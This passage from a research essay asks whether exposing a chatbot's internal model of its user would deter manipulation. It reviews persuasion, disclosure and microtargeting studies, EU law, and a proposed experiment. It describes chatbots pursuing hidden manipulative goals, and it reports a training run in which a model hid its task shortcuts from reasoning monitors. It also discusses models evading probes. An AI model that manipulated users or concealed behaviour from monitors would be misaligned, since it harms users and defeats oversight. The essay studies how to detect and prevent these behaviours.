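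When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But even a brief influence can lead someone to buy or donate, and they have still spent the money if they later change their mind.

### What an inspector would find

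These studies differ in how much information the AI needed about the person, and therefore in how much a readout of its user model could reveal.

| Study | What the AI knew about the person | What an inspector would also need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Arkin | The seeker's sensors, possible actions and goals | Whether the hider's clues were true |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy | A description of the user's character | Whether similar users got different advice |
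| Williams and colleagues, booking | Nothing about the individual was needed | Whether the booking had succeeded |
| Salvi and colleagues | Personal information, in some debates | Whether the arguments changed with that information |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinions and personal facts, in some conversations | Whether the factual claims were true |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | At least what the person wrote | Whether the factual claims were true |
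| Velez and colleagues | The user's view on one policy | What the chatbot's instructions were |

Inspecting the user model is most likely to help with the therapy chatbot, because the harm depends on the chatbot telling users apart. If a reading such as "easily persuaded" rose just before the bad advice, an inspector would know where to look. For the booking chatbot, even a perfect readout of the user model would reveal nothing wrong. For the covert political chatbot, the readout might contain only the user's opinion on one policy, which an honest chatbot could also know. The inspector would have to find the instruction to argue against that opinion.

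## Whether inspection deters manipulation

An inspectable user model could make manipulation rarer. Users might notice it and resist. Developers might find the behaviour and fix it, or train their models not to produce suspicious readings. Regulators and courts might use the readings as evidence, which would give companies a reason not to manipulate users. In each case someone has to act on what they see, and the evidence that they would do so is uneven.

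### Telling users what they are dealing with

Manipulation usually depends on concealment, so people who can see it happening should be harder to manipulate. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with labels and warnings. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author. The message raised support by about 10 points out of 100 in all three groups. Almost 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

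In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

The chatbot in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) gave advice to 488 Americans while pursuing a hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged replies that contained a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic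 and described the incentive behind it.

The table shows how far opinions moved in the direction the message or chatbot was pushing, in points out of 100.

| Study | What the participants learned | Shift without this information | Shift with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI model wrote the message | About 10 | About 10 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They were talking to an AI | 12.6 | 13.1 |
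| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Smith and colleagues | The chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives | 15.3 | 3.3 |

Knowing the chatbot's goal made a large difference, but knowing that it was an AI made none. At least 98 per cent of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew they were talking to an AI even when it wasn't labelled as one.

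Neither chatbot experiment included an honest chatbot for comparison, so the disclosures may have helped people recognise manipulation or may have made them resist everything the chatbot told them, including good advice. There are signs of general distrust in the DISARM study. Afterwards, participants in both groups trusted AI assistants less, and the belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among DISARM users. About 40 per cent of DISARM users' messages contained no pushback, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives.

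A developer would have to display the system's goal as well as its user model, because the user model alone would not contain the information that worked in these experiments.

### Seeing one's own profile

A user model might still protect people by showing them how someone has fitted a message to them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested a general warning of this kind. Participants took a test of openness to experience, a personality trait, and then rated 15 real political adverts from Facebook. Ten of the adverts suited their level of openness and five did not. Five of the ten matching adverts came with a pop-up, which in the later studies warned that the advert seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

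| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching adverts (5-point scale) | Reduction with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

The warning had a statistically significant effect only in the last study, and Carrella and colleagues consider even that effect negligible. But they counted any effect below 0.126 points as negligible, and the advantage of the matching adverts was 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning that removed more than half of that advantage could still have counted as negligible. The studies are therefore better evidence that a warning leaves some of the advantage in place than that it has no effect. They also measured how persuasive people found the adverts, not whether anyone changed their mind. Some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that an advert suited them. A chatbot's user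 model shown next to a recommendation could have the same effect.

The pop-up didn't tell people which trait the advert matched or where they stood on it. Knowing this can help people spot targeting. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021), 284 women looked at ten adverts for beauty products, half designed for extraverts and half for introverts, and judged which ones targeted them. Those who first filled in a short questionnaire and saw their extraversion score were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who saw their score on an irrelevant trait.

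A second experiment, with 544 women, separated the parts of this treatment. Reading a description of extraversion hardly improved accuracy (72 per cent, against 70 for an irrelevant description), but filling in the questionnaire without seeing a score raised it to 83 per cent. Personal information therefore helped more than a general explanation, but some of the benefit came from thinking about oneself rather than from seeing a profile. The women also knew their task was to look for targeting, which ordinary shoppers aren't doing. The pop-up studies suggest that spotting a targeted advert doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive.

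A Harvard Business School study by Kim, Barasz and John (2019) comes closer to measuring influence. According to The Intercept, participants saw versions of an advert that differed only in the text explaining why they were seeing it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite the study's finding that the advert was less effective when people learned that the advertiser had taken information from other websites or had inferred it without asking. A chatbot's user model consists largely of such inferences, so displaying it might also weaken the chatbot's influence. But people who object to how a company obtained information may reject good recommendations as well as bad ones.

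### What developers could find

Developers can examine many conversations at once, which helps them detect manipulation aimed at a small minority. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, as in one version of the simulated therapy chatbot, a test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Even if it includes one or two, the bad advice they receive hardly changes the average score. With a readout of the user model, a developer could pick out the conversations with a high reading for "easily persuaded", or steer the model towards that reading and see whether its advice gets worse.

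Reading the replies alone is an unreliable way to find manipulation. Two members of the DISARM team independently labelled the tactics and incentives in 100 replies from their chatbot. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so a score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The two researchers' agreement with each other scored between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model that classified the replies scored at most 0.11 for agreement with the researchers.

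Smith and colleagues therefore had DISARM read the chatbot's plan instead. They had instructed the chatbot to choose its tactic and incentive before writing each reply, so the interface could display the choice. This suggests that information from inside a system can reveal manipulation that its replies don't. But the plan showed what the chatbot was trying to do, not its model of the user, and a commercial chatbot doesn't have to write down such a plan.

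*Social Priors* (2026) offers weak evidence that a model's descriptions of its users can also be a warning sign about the model itself. The researchers trained several versions of a model to have different social attitudes. Words related to manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage appeared in 36 per cent of the antisocial version's descriptions, and in at most 8 per cent of any other version's. This word count doesn't show whether the model was planning to manipulate its users or suspected them of manipulating it. The antisocial version was also much more willing to help with malicious requests, scoring 0.27 against the original model's 0.03, so an ordinary test of behaviour would have caught it too. The descriptions would be more useful if they exposed a problem in a model that passes such tests.

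An audit also won't lead to a fix unless the developer wants one. A company that earns more from the $601 ticket could use the same readings to find other travellers who would pay for it.

### Training against the readout

A developer who can detect a suspicious reading could penalise it during training. If the model then stopped identifying users' weaknesses, all users would benefit, including those who never open a dashboard.

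An accident at Google suggests how this could go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts on tasks also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, shortcut-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

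Anyone who monitored the reasoning by counting such terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run and not part of any production model. Even at the end of the penalised run, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning had become less reliable but not useless.

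A penalty on readings of the user model might have a similar effect, although Google's result doesn't test this. If a developer penalises a chatbot whenever a probe reads "easily persuaded", the chatbot might stop treating such users differently. It might also go on exploiting them while representing them in a pattern that the probe can't detect, and the display would look the same in both cases. Choi and colleagues have already shown, with a single-layer decoder, that a change in the readout need not produce the expected change in behaviour. However, an activation pattern that the network needs for other purposes may be harder to disguise than a sentence of written reasoning. A cautious developer would keep at least one method of reading the user model out of training and use it only for checking.

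Rewarding openness may be safer than punishing suspicious content. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The measure is mutual information:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning R. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less useful, and the method made it easier to monitor in all three, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor.

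A developer could similarly reward a model for describing its user in a way that helps predict the model's reply. But a description can predict the reply without revealing why the model chose it. For example, "The user will pay for comfort" predicts the $601 ticket whether the agent is serving the traveller or exploiting them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban, in Article 5, applies when a system meets all of these conditions:

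- It uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The therapy chatbot that encouraged drug use would probably meet the last condition, but an overpriced flight might not. A distorting effect is enough to meet the second condition, so a regulator need not prove that anyone aimed to distort behaviour, although the word "purposefully" makes this debatable.

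Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A user model could be important evidence in such a case. If changing the reading "in debt" changed which loans a chatbot recommended, a regulator would have good grounds to suspect it of exploiting debtors. Gullibility is not on the list, so a reading of "easily persuaded" would matter mainly under the general ban.

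The Act's transparency rules for chatbots are less demanding. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. That information made no difference in the British experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better template in the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which doesn't cover chatbots. It requires political advertisers who use personal data for targeting to explain the main criteria and the logic behind them.

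The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them and to have errors corrected. Inferences can count as personal data, since in 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's data. A user can therefore ask to see a stored entry such as "gender: male" and have it corrected if it is wrong. An entry such as "easily persuaded" is harder to dispute because it is a judgement. It is unclear how these rights would apply to an implicit user model, which the company may never have stored or read.

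For some automated decisions, people can also demand an explanation. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

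An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is close to what an audit with paired conversations finds. But the right to such an explanation covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it could apply to a refused loan but probably not to a chatbot's choice of which charger to recommend. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to both laws. One amendment would let companies refuse access requests that they can show to be abusive, so the right of access may become narrower than the one the Court interpreted.

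Liability could also discourage inspection. A company that keeps readable user models creates evidence that others can use against it, and it can avoid this by never reading its chatbot's activations. Unless the law requires such records, a company has less reason to keep them if they would reveal wrongdoing.

### The costs of exposure

A readable user model is also useful to people who want to manipulate the user. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a legal study of personalised advertising, discusses the worry that companies could detect when someone is tired or otherwise easy to persuade and show them adverts then. A chatbot whose user has told it about their debts, illnesses and arguments could supply a much more detailed list of such moments.

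Outsiders could take the profile too. *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) describes how an attacker could use the site's ad-targeting tools to learn highly private facts about a particular person, without paying anything or being their Facebook friend. Those tools were not meant to reveal anyone's profile. A page that displays the whole profile in plain English would be easier to exploit. For example, an abusive partner with the user's password could read it.

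The risk is greatest when inspection creates a record that didn't exist before. A model's activations are hard to read and disappear after use unless someone saves them, but a log of readings such as "lonely" or "in debt" can leak years later. A developer could show the readings during the conversation and then delete them, which would protect the user's privacy but destroy evidence that an auditor or court might need.

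Correcting the user model also has a drawback, because more accurate information can make deception more effective, as it did for Wagner and Arkin's robot.

A display can also reassure people when it shouldn't. Karny and colleagues found that users liked a chart of a chatbot's traits, but it didn't make them better at predicting unwanted behaviour. Smith and colleagues warn of a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they should leave. The danger is greater when the display is incomplete, as some chatbots' memory pages are, because users may assume the chatbot has made no worrying inferences if none are listed.

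### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether showing people an AI system's model of them makes it harder for the system to manipulate them. TalkTuner's users saw such a model, but the chatbot wasn't trying to manipulate them. Cheng and colleagues call it an open question how users will respond to seeing a model's assumptions about them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool called Latent Mirror that would let users, for example, ask why an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and change the assumption behind it.

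A suitable experiment could use the shop's chatbot that sells phone chargers. Participants would get real money and keep whatever they didn't spend. A quiz beforehand would identify those who believe that cheap chargers ruin batteries, and the chatbot would store this belief in a written record. Half the participants would talk to an honest chatbot that corrects the belief and recommends a cheap charger. The other half would talk to a manipulative one that exploits the belief to sell an expensive charger of the same quality. Both chatbots would base their advice only on the written record, so the researchers could be sure that the display was accurate.

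Each half would be divided into five groups with different displays.

| Display | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| None | How well the manipulation works without any protection |
| A warning that the chatbot adapts its advice to each user | Whether a general warning is enough |
| A plausible profile of someone else | Whether the content of the profile matters |
| The chatbot's actual user model | Whether exposing the user model protects people |
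| The actual user model and the chatbot's goal | Whether people also need to know the goal |

The main measure would be how many people follow the chatbot's recommendation. A good display should make them less likely to follow the manipulative chatbot without putting them off the honest one:

D = (M₀ − M₁) − (H₀ − H₁)

D is (M₀ − M₁) − (H₀ − H₁), where M₀ and M₁ are the percentages of people who follow the manipulative chatbot without and with the display, and H₀ and H₁ are the same percentages for the honest chatbot. If the display lowers the percentage who follow the manipulative chatbot from 60 to 40 and the percentage who follow the honest one from 80 to 75, D is 15 points. If both fall by 20 points, D is zero, and the display has only made people distrustful. Detecting a D of 10 points would take about 800 people in each of the ten groups. That is a large study of about 8,000 people,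 but about a tenth of the size of the British research on political persuasion.

Both chatbots would display the same entry about chargers, so seeing it could protect people only by prompting them to question the advice or check the belief. The researchers should therefore also measure whether participants still hold the false belief afterwards. At the end, they should explain what the chatbot did and ask participants whether they object, because influence that people accept once they understand it isn't manipulation under the definition used here.

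The results would count against the idea if the actual user model protected people no better than the general warning or a stranger's profile. They would count against it more strongly if participants who saw the user model trusted the manipulative chatbot more and bought more of the expensive chargers. If only the display that included the chatbot's goal worked, developers should focus on exposing goals. A promising result would still need to be repeated over several weeks, since people may stop looking at a familiar display. It would also need to be repeated with readings from a network's activations, which can be wrong.

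A second experiment could test whether access to the user model helps developers detect manipulation. Researchers would give teams of auditors several chatbots, some of which manipulate a small minority of users. Half of the teams could only talk to the chatbots, while the other half could also read and steer the chatbots' user models. If both groups found the same number of manipulative chatbots in the same time, with the same number of false alarms, access to the user models would not have helped.
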